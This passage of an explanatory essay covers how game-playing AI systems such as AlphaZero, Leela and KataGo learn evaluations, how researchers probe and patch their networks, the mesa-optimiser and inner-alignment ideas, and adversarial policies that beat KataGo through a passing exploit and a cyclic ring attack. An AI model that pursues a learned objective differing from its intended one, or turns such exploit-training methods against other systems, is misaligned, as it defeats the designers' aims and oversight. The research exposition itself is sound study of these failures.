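The curve is steepest at x₀, so moving x₀ keeps points relevant when one side is far ahead. For a player leading by 40, ten more points add 0.12 with x₀ at 40 but only 0.02 with x₀ at 0. Wu fixed the shape of the curve, but its centre depends on the prediction of the network being trained, so that prediction influences what the next search maximises.

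KataGo's network still predicts wins and losses separately from the margin, and the search combines them. Because the policy learns to copy this search, it also comes to favor larger margins. Wu also trained the network to predict who will own each point of the board, which speeds up learning without changing the objective. Without the ownership and score targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

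### Encoding, game length and search settings

The input encoding limits what an evaluation can depend on. AlphaZero describes a chess position with 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. The planes show the pieces in the last eight positions, repetitions, castling rights, the player's colour, the move count and the number of moves without progress. Without the no-progress count, the network would have to give a winning position the same value whether 40 moves or one remained before the 50-move draw.

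The encoding can also make a useful pattern easier to learn. Chen and colleagues trained small WallGo networks with different inputs for the same amount of computation. Adding two planes that mark the squares each player can reach in one turn raised the average win rate against the other versions from 27 to 79 percent. The program still had to learn from results that high mobility is good. In one position it gave up a point of territory to keep a stone two steps from the main fight instead of three. But the choice of feature reflects human judgement about the game, much as Stockfish's mobility term did. KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training without its Go-specific inputs, such as those that mark ladders, and two small shortcuts for ending games.

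AlphaZero's game-length limit turns slow wins into draws, which affects the values it learns. If the program often reaches the limit from a winning position, training pulls that position's value towards 0. The unreliable labels in Braun's chess program came from the same kind of cutoff. When Tomašev and colleagues let pawns move backwards, they had to adjust the related 50-move rule, because players could otherwise have kept resetting the count by moving pawns back and forth. In Go, AlphaZero stops long games and scores them under Tromp-Taylor rules, which are easy for a computer to apply. Details of these rules later mattered in an attack on KataGo.

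Search settings affect the evaluation by changing how well the program plays. In ordinary chess, White scored 54.1 percent in AlphaZero's games at the end of training, 51.8 percent at one second per move and 50.8 percent at one minute per move. On the scale from −1 to +1, these averages are 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The network learns from the training games, so its value for the opening position should be near 0.08, although stronger play gives a result closer to zero. Part of the drop from 0.08 to 0.04 may come from differences in how many opening moves the program chose at random, but the one-second and one-minute games used the same procedure.

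### Changing the objective at playing time

Some programs let a user change what the search maximises after training. The oldest such setting is contempt, which Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* defines as the program's estimated superiority over its opponent. The program uses this estimate to score draws, so when it is set as the stronger player, it scores a draw as slightly bad and avoids early ones.

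AlphaZero's single value is a poor basis for adjusting how much a draw is worth. A value of −0.1 could mean 45 percent wins and 55 percent losses, or 90 percent draws and 10 percent losses, and a new draw score should affect these cases very differently. Since February 2019, Leela Chess Zero's network has predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes two attempts to use the win, draw and loss probabilities. In 2020 the developers let users change the draw score in the search, but this had little effect on the openings Leela chose. The 2023 version adjusts the three probabilities for the strength of both players. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler gives the example of a user who sets the opponent as 400 Elo points weaker and seeks openings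 that maximise the winning chances. The search then favours sharper play. The same Elo difference has less effect when the user sets a higher rating for the general level of play, as Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains.

Users of KataGo can change the rules, the board size and the komi (the points that compensate White for moving second) after training. They can do this only because Wu varied these settings in the training games and gave them to the network as inputs.

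These settings have limited effect because they do not change the network's weights. Contempt does not alter Leela's policy, so the search still starts from moves that suited the original objective. The developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions per move to get the intended result. Setting a lower rating does not weaken the search, so Leela will still find combinations that players at that level would miss.

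A setting also cannot supply experience that training lacked. With contempt turned up, Leela played reasonably after giving up as much as a rook and a knight, but poorly when the missing piece was a bishop that its own pawns would otherwise have blocked in. Such positions never arise in normal games, so the network has probably learned little about them. Changing the draw score cannot create winning chances either. Leela's Armageddon play suffered because White so rarely beats a strong modern engine from the starting position.

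### Stockfish's neural evaluation

Replacing the weighted sum with the NNUE network gained Stockfish about 90 Elo points in each of two tests in 2020, one of 60,000 games and the other of 40,000. The developers trained the network on evaluations that moderate-depth searches had produced for millions of positions. Samuel's checkers program also trained its immediate evaluation to match the result of looking ahead.

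The training target can mix two sources. The trainer's code, in *lightning module*, uses

target = λ · (search score, converted to an expected result) + (1 − λ) · (actual game result)

If the search score corresponds to an expected result of 0.7 and the player lost, λ = 0.75 gives a target of 0.525. At λ = 1, the game result has no effect, so the rules of chess affect the evaluation only through the program that produced the scores. The early training runs discussed in *Pytorch NNUE training* (2020), a developers' forum thread, all used λ = 1. In *NNUE* (2022), another thread, the developer of the chess program Arasan reports using 0.75 and believes that Stockfish was still using 1.

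From 2021 that program was increasingly Leela. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela's team supplied billions of positions for Stockfish 14. The release notes for Stockfish 18 describe a training process that can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. Much of Stockfish's evaluation thus comes from a network that learned by AlphaZero's method, although Stockfish's developers never ran that training loop themselves.

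Stockfish's developers kept the old evaluation in the code for three years before deleting it in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*. Since Stockfish 15.1, a score of +1 has reflected the likelihood of winning rather than an advantage of one pawn.

Stockfish's developers lost the contempt setting when they moved from a hand-written evaluation to NNUE. Birchfield (2021), in the forum thread *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, quotes the note that accompanied its removal. The setting had worked with the hand-written evaluation, but the developers had tried hard to build a version for NNUE and "nothing really worked". Another participant explains that the old setting relied on a stronger player's advantage being larger while more material remains on the board. That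 is easy to write into a formula based on material. Contempt can also work with a neural network, though, since Leela's developers managed it two years later with one that predicts draws separately.

People still choose the training data, λ and the network's design for Stockfish's evaluation, and they write the search. For Stockfish 18, they added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, a concept any chess player would recognise. But they can no longer double the weight on king safety, because the network has no separate term for it.

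### Has control passed to the loop?

One reading of this history is that control has passed from the programmer to the training loop. The piece values support this reading, since nobody chose 1.98 pawns for a bishop. The people who chose the rules often could not have predicted their effects. Before training, Tomašev and colleagues thought that a ban on castling might produce more attacks, because kings would be exposed, or fewer, because attacking would leave a player's own king too vulnerable. They had to train the program to find out. They also call the effect of counting stalemate as a win an open question in the chess world. After seeing the games, Kramnik concluded that it changes little.

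The rival claim is that control only moves to whoever writes the rules and the final score. In support of this, changes to either had large effects, sometimes in a direction people could foresee. Giving pawns more moves made them more valuable. Anyone can use the weight on points in KataGo to calculate in advance how much risk is worth taking for an extra point. When the score didn't account for something, such as the speed of a win, the program's play became arbitrary.

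In expert iteration, people decide what counts as success, but the training loop determines which positions are rated as promising. People can influence those ratings only indirectly. Changing the rules or the score requires new training and may alter every evaluation at once. In Stockfish 8, people made both decisions and could correct one judgement about positions without affecting most of the others.

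The word "only" in the second claim is too strong for another reason. The input encoding, the length limit and the search settings also influence the result, and Stockfish's network learned much of its evaluation from another program's scores. The claim is easiest to defend in chess and Go, where DeepMind could take the rules and the score of a win from tradition. In tasks without such a score, somebody has to write one or train a model to provide one.

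## What the trained network contains

Unlike Stockfish 8's evaluation, AlphaZero's network has no separate term for king safety, but it may still compute something similar when it calculates its policy and value from the board. Researchers can test for this by recording the numbers inside the network as it evaluates different positions and checking whether they track king safety or another concept that chess players know.

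### How a linear probe works

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, ran this test on a chess network with 20 layers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, or activations, 256 for each square of the board. A linear probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations that estimates the value of a concept:

estimate = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are activations. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to positions where they already know the concept's value. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games for fitting and others for testing. The fitting does not change the network.

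The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful one could compute the concept from the piece positions itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. McGrath's group also penalised large weights, which sets most of them to zero, so each probe relies on a small part of the layer.

The score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

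A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average. At 0.75, its squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would give. The group also ran the same probes on the raw board input. If a probe does better on a layer than on the input, the network has computed something that makes the concept easier to extract.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

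The concepts came from the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation, plus 116 that the group wrote, such as whether a position contains a fork or a pin. Many could be read from the network. For Stockfish's total score, accuracy was very low at first, began to climb after 16,000 of the million training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. For many other concepts, accuracy began to rise at around 32,000 steps.

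Different concepts appear at different depths. Probes for checks and for captures of the queen improve over the early layers, which suggests that the network computes possible moves there. This takes several layers because each step passes information only between neighbouring squares, and a bishop can cross the whole board. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate improve all the way through the network. Probes for Stockfish's measures of threats and material are most accurate in an early layer and then get worse. The later layers may discard this information after using it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. A few concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, never become readable.

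McGrath and colleagues also asked which concepts predict the network's value output. Material began to predict it at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Tomašev's group had estimated piece values from the results of AlphaZero's games. McGrath and colleagues fitted a similar formula to the network's own value estimates, and by 128,000 steps the piece values were close to the conventional ones.

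Kramnik came to a similar conclusion from games between versions at different stages of training, before he saw these measurements. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it had learned the value of material. He credited the version at 64,000 steps with evaluating king safety better, and the one at 128,000 with better predicting which attacks would succeed.

A second training run produced much the same concepts at the same stages, but opening preferences varied between runs. After White plays the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four trained networks gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90 percent. The other two gave it less than 8 percent and preferred a different standard reply. The two replies are about equally good, so each run came to prefer one of them by chance.

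### What probes cannot show

A successful probe shows that a concept can be estimated from the information in a layer. It doesn't show that the network uses that information, or that it represents the concept itself rather than something correlated with it. There is also no r² threshold above which a concept counts as present. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the network may hold the information in a form the probe misses, or may evaluate threats differently from Stockfish.

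McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search plays exchanges out before evaluating. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture.

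Probes can also find only the concepts that somebody thought to test.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that chess players don't have. They represented each concept as a direction in a layer's activations and looked for the direction with the smallest weights that satisfied the conditions defining the concept. The method uses the search tree as well as the network, so it can find concepts that explain a plan lasting several moves.

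The group then kept only the candidate concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. A concept also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system with no knowledge of it did better on a related task after learning it. For each concept that passed, the group collected chess positions in which it mattered.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and then tried more positions. All four improved. In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where they are attacking, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side.

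The study had only four players, which is a very small sample. It measured how often they found AlphaZero's move and compared their scores with their own earlier attempts, so familiarity with this kind of exercise may explain part of the gain. The study does show that expert players can learn at least some of what self-play produced, but it doesn't show that the concepts won them more games.

### Learned optimisers

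Whether the network itself searches for good moves, and if so what it searches for, is a separate question from what information it encodes about a position.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Most neural networks may be like the bottle cap, because gradient descent did the optimising in advance. But training could also produce a network that runs its own search, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser.

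They worry that such a network would have an objective nobody wrote. Training selects an objective because it leads to good results on the training examples, and a different objective from the intended one could do that just as well. In their example, a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for doors or for red things. The difference would only show in a maze with blue doors, where a capable program looking for red things would use its navigation skill to reach something other than the door.

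AlphaZero as a whole is an optimiser under this definition. Hubinger and colleagues describe programs of this kind as hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics. The search's objective is also partly learned, because it ranks moves using the network's value estimate v except where it reaches finished games. It remains uncertain whether the network itself contains a second search that nobody coded.

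### Does a built-in search remove the need for another?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that learned heuristics alone do not scale well to games like chess and Go, where most positions are new. They think a program trained to play chess well without a hard-coded search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. They also suggest hard-coding the search as a possible remedy, because the more optimisation the code does, the less the learned part has to do.

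They support the first claim with a simple model. Suppose training has a total effort P to spend on N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building an internal search of strength x costs f(x), and the rest of the effort is divided among the N situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

An internal search contributes more when the task is more varied. For example, suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, and the internal search contributes 5 of a total of 1,002.5. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50, and the search contributes 50 of a total of 125, or 40 percent.

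However, the remedy doesn't follow from the model. If a coded search adds a fixed amount to every situation, it raises the total but doesn't change the best x. It reduces the benefit of an internal search only if the two duplicate work, for example by finding the same tactics.

Expert iteration gives a further reason to doubt that a coded search removes the pressure on the network to search internally. The policy loss compares the output of a single pass through the network with the result of hundreds of simulations, so it penalises the network for failing to predict a move even if the coded search would have found that move anyway. One way to predict the search's result is to compute part of the search internally. McGrath and colleagues make this argument, and take the fact that mate threats can be read from the network as a sign that it looks at least one move ahead instead of relying on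 the search to do so.

The network's fixed depth limits how much search it can do internally, because a pass through 15 or 20 layers can't carry out 800 simulations one after another. Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on computing time to favour ready-made heuristics over internal search. A network trained on search results might therefore combine many heuristics with a short look-ahead where it helps most.

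### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, running it without any search. The network had been trained on search results produced by an earlier network, which should encourage look-ahead. It is a transformer, the design used in language models, with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares' activations store information about a move.

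The group started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the solver's move after the opponent's reply.

Unlike a probe, their main method, activation patching, changes the network's computation. The researchers alter a position slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer works. They run the network on both positions, then copy the activations for one square in one layer from the altered position into the run on the original. If the probability the network assigns to the winning move drops, the network was using information in that square's original activations.

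The measure of each patch's effect was the drop in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important other square lowered them by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent. The network was therefore using information stored on a square that matters mainly because of a future move.

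The group also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carries the information about the third move from its landing square to that of the first move. Blocking this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

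A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what the trained network had learned rather than from the probe itself.

These results count against the claim that a coded search removes any need for a network to look ahead. They don't show how much look-ahead a network would learn if it were trained to win without search. Testing that would require comparing two similar networks, one trained on search results and one trained to win without search, and Jenner's group studied only the first kind. Their puzzles were also unusually tactical. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

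### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how far ahead the same network looks and whether it compares lines. Using patching and probes, Cruz found information about the fifth move and weak information about the seventh, which appears to be close to the limit. In some puzzles, the head Jenner's group identified also carried information back from the fifth move. That head mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other positions.

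To look for signs that the network compares lines of play, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disrupting the landing square of one first move made the other more likely, which would be expected however the network chose between them. Disrupting the third move of one line often also made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network were weighing the two continuations against each other.

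The effects varied greatly with the pattern of moves. Probes could read the opponent's replies, but those replies had no clear direct influence. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn that certain arrangements of pieces go with a sacrifice followed by mate, and store the mating square, without working through the moves in order.

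### When the last layers override the solution

Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not choose it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of the same network into its policy output to see which move it would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. Playing strength rose slowly through most of the network, reaching an Elo rating of 1,117 after layer 11, then climbed to 1,356, 1,670 and 2,268 over the last three layers. This faster rise starts in the layer that contains Jenner's attention head. That is consistent with look-ahead making the network stronger, but these layers also do other things, and the policy output was trained only on activations from the last one.

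In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and found 8,648 of them using filters similar to those that yielded 23,601 solved puzzles. The network still seemed to look ahead in forgotten puzzles, since a probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

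The correct moves were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and in 68 percent of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move. The group used terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation as a measure and found that late layers shift towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They then added a fixed change to the activations of one late layer, about half as large as the activations and chosen to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. With this change, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Changes in random directions helped far less.

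Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the search itself favours the quiet move, which would mean the network had learned correctly from it. The search put 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move on average, so the training target would have favoured the solution, but positions like these probably never came up in training. Cautious play is usually right in ordinary games, and the network seems to have generalized it to positions where it is wrong.

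The causal tests cover only one network, and the Stockfish terms are proxies for whatever the network represents. Puzzles also overstate how often cautious moves fail, because the winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice or the start of a forcing sequence.

### Chess without search

Several networks play chess at a high level in a single pass. AlphaGo Zero's network had already played strong Go without search in 2017. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) credits that transformer with grandmaster-level strength without search. It also presents its own network, which recognises a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and finds the only move that draws. Fortresses are hard for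 programs that rely on search, because no line of play they can reach shows that the stronger side will never break through.

Later networks are stronger. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe Leela's 240-million-weight BT5 network as near-superhuman without search. They connected it to a small language model and trained the combination with a loop much like expert iteration. The combined model analyses the positions after its most promising moves, merges these analyses into an explanation of the current position, and learns to produce that explanation directly. Over seven rounds its estimated rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the 2,730 of the median grandmaster in fast games on the website Lichess. Part of this gain may come from the language model learning to use what BT5 already computes.

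None of this establishes whether the networks search internally. Under Hubinger's definition, that depends on how a network computes its moves, and a large enough store of heuristics could also produce strong play. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss's network may have learned to look ahead, because its design and strength are similar to Leela's, but they did not examine Ruoss's network. All of these networks learned from programs that search, so their strength is not evidence that a network could play as well without search somewhere in its training.

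### An objective other than winning?

A learned optimiser needs both a search over alternatives and an internal objective for choosing between them. There is partial evidence of search in Leela's network, which represents future moves and uses them, and shows some signs of comparing two lines of play.

None of these studies reports an internal objective other than winning. The experiments by Jenner's group and Cruz are only weak evidence that no other objective exists, because they were designed to locate future moves, not the standard by which the network chooses among them.

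The preference for safe play in the forgotten puzzles is the closest thing to a rival objective, but it looks more like a misplaced bias in the policy than a separate goal. If the network were searching for safe positions, its look-ahead should favour safe lines, but it represented the winning sacrifice instead. The network's value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen move in 97 percent of these puzzles. The coded search can correct the bias. Given enough simulations, the full program finds the winning move, although it needs more of them than it would if the policy came from the second-to-last layer.

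## Where the learned evaluation departs from the objective

In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the search could override the policy because the network's value output usually rated the right move higher. When the value output is wrong, the search has no more reliable signal until it reaches finished games. Attacks on Go programs have shown that a program far stronger than any human can be wrong for most of a game about who is winning.

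### What alignment means for a game player

People usually judge a Go program by how often it wins, but a program can lose either because it plays badly or because it optimizes for something other than winning. A weak program may be aligned with the objective of winning and still lose to a moderately good amateur. A misaligned program may have a powerful search but a value network that rates positions by something unrelated to winning, such as the number of its own stones in the corners. A longer search would only make that program better at filling corners.

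A real program can combine the two. If AlphaGo Zero's network overrates certain positions, the search favors moves that lead to them, so more simulations can make its play worse, as in the earlier example with a wrong value for move B.

Researchers often divide alignment into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the reward the designers coded agrees with what they want. Inner alignment, for a program like AlphaZero, means that the learned value function agrees with the reward the program eventually receives. *Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the term "inner alignment" for networks that run a search of their own, but a value function can disagree with the reward even if its network runs no such search.

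In a board game, the only reward is the outcome z at the end. The value v of a position is correct if it equals the average z of the games continued from that position. This definition doesn't specify who plays those games or how much a rare error matters.

Training minimises the value's average squared error over positions from self-play. Suppose the network gives a player a 99 percent chance of winning (v = 0.98) in a position that the player always loses. The squared error is (−1 − 0.98)² = 3.92, close to the maximum of 4. If one training position in 100,000 is like this, these positions add only about 0.00004 to the average. The value can therefore match the reward almost perfectly on average and still be badly wrong in positions that an opponent can bring about.

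### Three gaps

The coded score may differ from what people intended. When AlphaZero gave up its queen in positions it was winning anyway, this did not lower its score. More training on the same score would not remove such moves.

Even when games are scored correctly, the value v predicts results between copies of the same program. Suppose a player would lose against perfect play, so v⋆ = −1, but the opponent can win only with a plan that the program finds in one game out of 100. Self-play from this position gives the player an average result of 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98, and training moves v towards that number. More games between the same players would not correct this estimate, which is accurate for self-play but badly wrong against an opponent who knows the plan.

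Training does not constrain the network's value estimates for positions that self-play avoids. The network still evaluates these positions, but its estimates depend entirely on how it generalises from other positions.

### How self-play preserves an error

A position can stay outside the training data because of a cycle:

1. The network gives a good move a very low prior, perhaps because the move led to losses early in training, when the program could not follow it up.
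2. The search spends few or no simulations on the move, so the search policy π gives it a probability close to zero.
3. The program almost never plays the move. The positions after it do not enter the replay buffer, and no game results correct their values.
4. Training moves the prior towards π, which is close to zero, and the next search begins with the same low prior.

The exploration noise can break this cycle for a single move, but a plan that needs several unusual moves in a row is much harder to discover. If the program plays each of five necessary moves with a probability of 10 percent, the plan appears in one game out of 100,000, or about 290 times in the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run. At 1 percent per move, the plan appears once in ten billion games, and the run would probably never include it.

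A program that acts alone tends to correct values that are too high, because it heads for positions it overrates, gets bad results and learns from them. It stays away from positions it underrates, so it gets no results that would correct those values.

In self-play, both sides use the same network and the game is zero-sum, so a network that overrates a position for White also underrates it for Black. White plays towards the position, but Black avoids it. The copies can therefore share a serious error without ever testing it, whereas an outside opponent has no reason to avoid the position.

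### When policy and value disagree

In small games that have been solved, a computer can work out the result of perfect play, so researchers can compare the learned value with the correct result in every position. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on three such games, Tic-Tac-Toe, a 4 × 4 version of it and Connect Four.

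AlphaZero quickly learned to play Tic-Tac-Toe perfectly when it used search. Yet a check of its value output in every legal position found many large errors. A squared error above 1 means that the network predicted a loss in a won position, or a win in a lost one. Some errors were above 3.5, which in a won position requires a value below −0.87. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited.

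In some positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment. AlphaZero's loss function allows it because it has separate terms for the policy and the value, and neither term penalises disagreement between the two. Search can hide the problem, since a program may play perfectly without entering the positions it misjudges.

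To measure the disagreement, the group turned the values into a second policy:

πᵥ(a) = exp(v(position after a)) / (the sum of exp(v(position after b)) over all legal moves b)

Here v is from the point of view of the player making the move. The misalignment score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, πᵥ), which measures how far the search policy π is from πᵥ.

A weakness of the misalignment score is that it can be high even when a decisive search policy agrees with the values. Because v lies between −1 and +1, πᵥ can never make one move more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as another, however clear the choice is. In the example with moves A, B and C, whose values are 0, +0.4 and −0.2, πᵥ is about (0.30, 0.45, 0.25). The search policy scores 0.05 after eight simulations. After 800, the search puts 92 percent of its visits on B, the move with the highest value, and the score rises to 0.51.

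This may explain why a version of AlphaZero that the group trained from random starting positions had a higher misalignment score than ordinary AlphaZero. The random starts meant that it met every Tic-Tac-Toe position many times, and it made almost no large value errors. Grupen's group take this as a sign that accurate values and consistent outputs are separate properties. The limited range of πᵥ is another possible reason for the higher score.

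Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. In self-play, the program chooses some of its moves from πᵥ instead of from the search policy. For every position it stores, it creates rotated, reflected and colour-swapped versions and adds the one whose value differs most from the original's.

The 4 × 4 game and Connect Four have too many positions to check them all, so for these games the group had a trained AlphaZero play itself 100,000 times, always choosing the move with the lowest search probability. They collected endgame positions where AlphaZero's squared value error was above 1 and evaluated both programs on them.

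| Positions | Measure | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe, unfamiliar positions | Value error | 1.44 | 0.64 | over 50% |
| 4 × 4 Tic-Tac-Toe, 10,241 endgames | Value error | 2.63 | 1.20 | 55% |
| 4 × 4 Tic-Tac-Toe, 10,241 endgames | Misalignment | 1.41 | 0.327 | 76% |
| Connect Four, 52,768 endgames | Value error | 2.36 | 1.29 | 45% |
| Connect Four, 52,768 endgames | Misalignment | 0.975 | 0.425 | 56.5% |

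The errors remain large despite the large reductions. An error above 1 is possible only if the position is won or lost, so a network that predicted a draw in all of these endgames would have an error of exactly 1. VISA-VIS had a higher error than that in both larger games. The comparison also favours VISA-VIS, because the group selected the positions for AlphaZero's mistakes and not for VISA-VIS's.

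It is also unclear why the remedy helps. Because πᵥ spreads its probability widely, choosing moves from it leads to more varied positions in the training games. That could reduce value errors even if forcing the two outputs to agree had no effect.

Grupen's group suspect that the same faults cause the failures of much stronger programs, but their experiments used small networks and at most 50 simulations per move.

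### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to exploit the errors of one particular system.

The adversary is trained by expert iteration, but it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves. When it searches, it chooses its own moves in the usual way and draws the replies from KataGo's policy network. The adversary can run that network on any position but has no access to the weights. In the games, it can only place stones or pass.

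The adversary started from random weights, so it would have lost every game to a full-strength KataGo and had little to learn from. The team first trained it against an early version of KataGo and moved to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. Towards the end of the second attack's training, they also gradually increased KataGo's search. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network they attacked.

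To show that their attack exploited KataGo and wasn't just a better Go player, Wang and colleagues looked for a circle of results like that of rock-paper-scissors. They found that the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary.

### Passing too early

The first attack depends on how a game of Go ends. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not have saved them, and remove those stones before counting. Tromp-Taylor rules omit this step. Each player scores a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in an area that only their stones border.

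The adversary secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controls. A human would consider these stones dead and KataGo the clear winner. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary wins because its scattered stones prevent KataGo from scoring the empty points around them.

This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo's. Wang's team estimated that even without search, KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional.

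KataGo's loss after passing was a failure by its own standard, because its training objective was the coded score. Some people objected that it had merely passed as a sensible human would, and many players would call it the moral winner. The exploit does rely on the rule set and would fail under human scoring. But the team used a modified form of Tromp-Taylor rules that removes some stones with no chance of survival, and KataGo still lost. KataGo receives the rules as an input and had trained on variants of these rules, with no other setting more common in its training data. The team had also switched off its optional features for human-style play.

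Searching with just eight visits per move reduced KataGo's losses to the usual version of the attack to 15 percent of games, although a more computationally intensive version that simulates KataGo's search still won 88 percent. Search probably helps partly because the game is only two passes from ending, so simulations soon reach a position that can be scored under the rules.

The team then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids it to pass while passing could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. However, the rule created a new weakness in seki, a standoff where whoever moves first loses their stones. The right choice there can be to pass, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.

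### The cyclic attack

When the team repeated the training against KataGo with the passing rule, the adversary learned a different strategy. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. It then fills the empty points next to the ring, which captures it and decides the game. KataGo usually has time to save the ring but does not detect the danger.

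The adversary used 600 visits per move in these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

Wang's team estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but it is not a practical defence, because ten million visits would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. How much it helps at that level is also uncertain, because with only 50 games the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 percent.

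Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability:

exploitability = best expected result that any opponent can get − value of the game under perfect play

Nobody can calculate the best possible opponent for KataGo, but any adversary's results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, the value under perfect play averages 0. One adversary wins 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its expected result is 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1.

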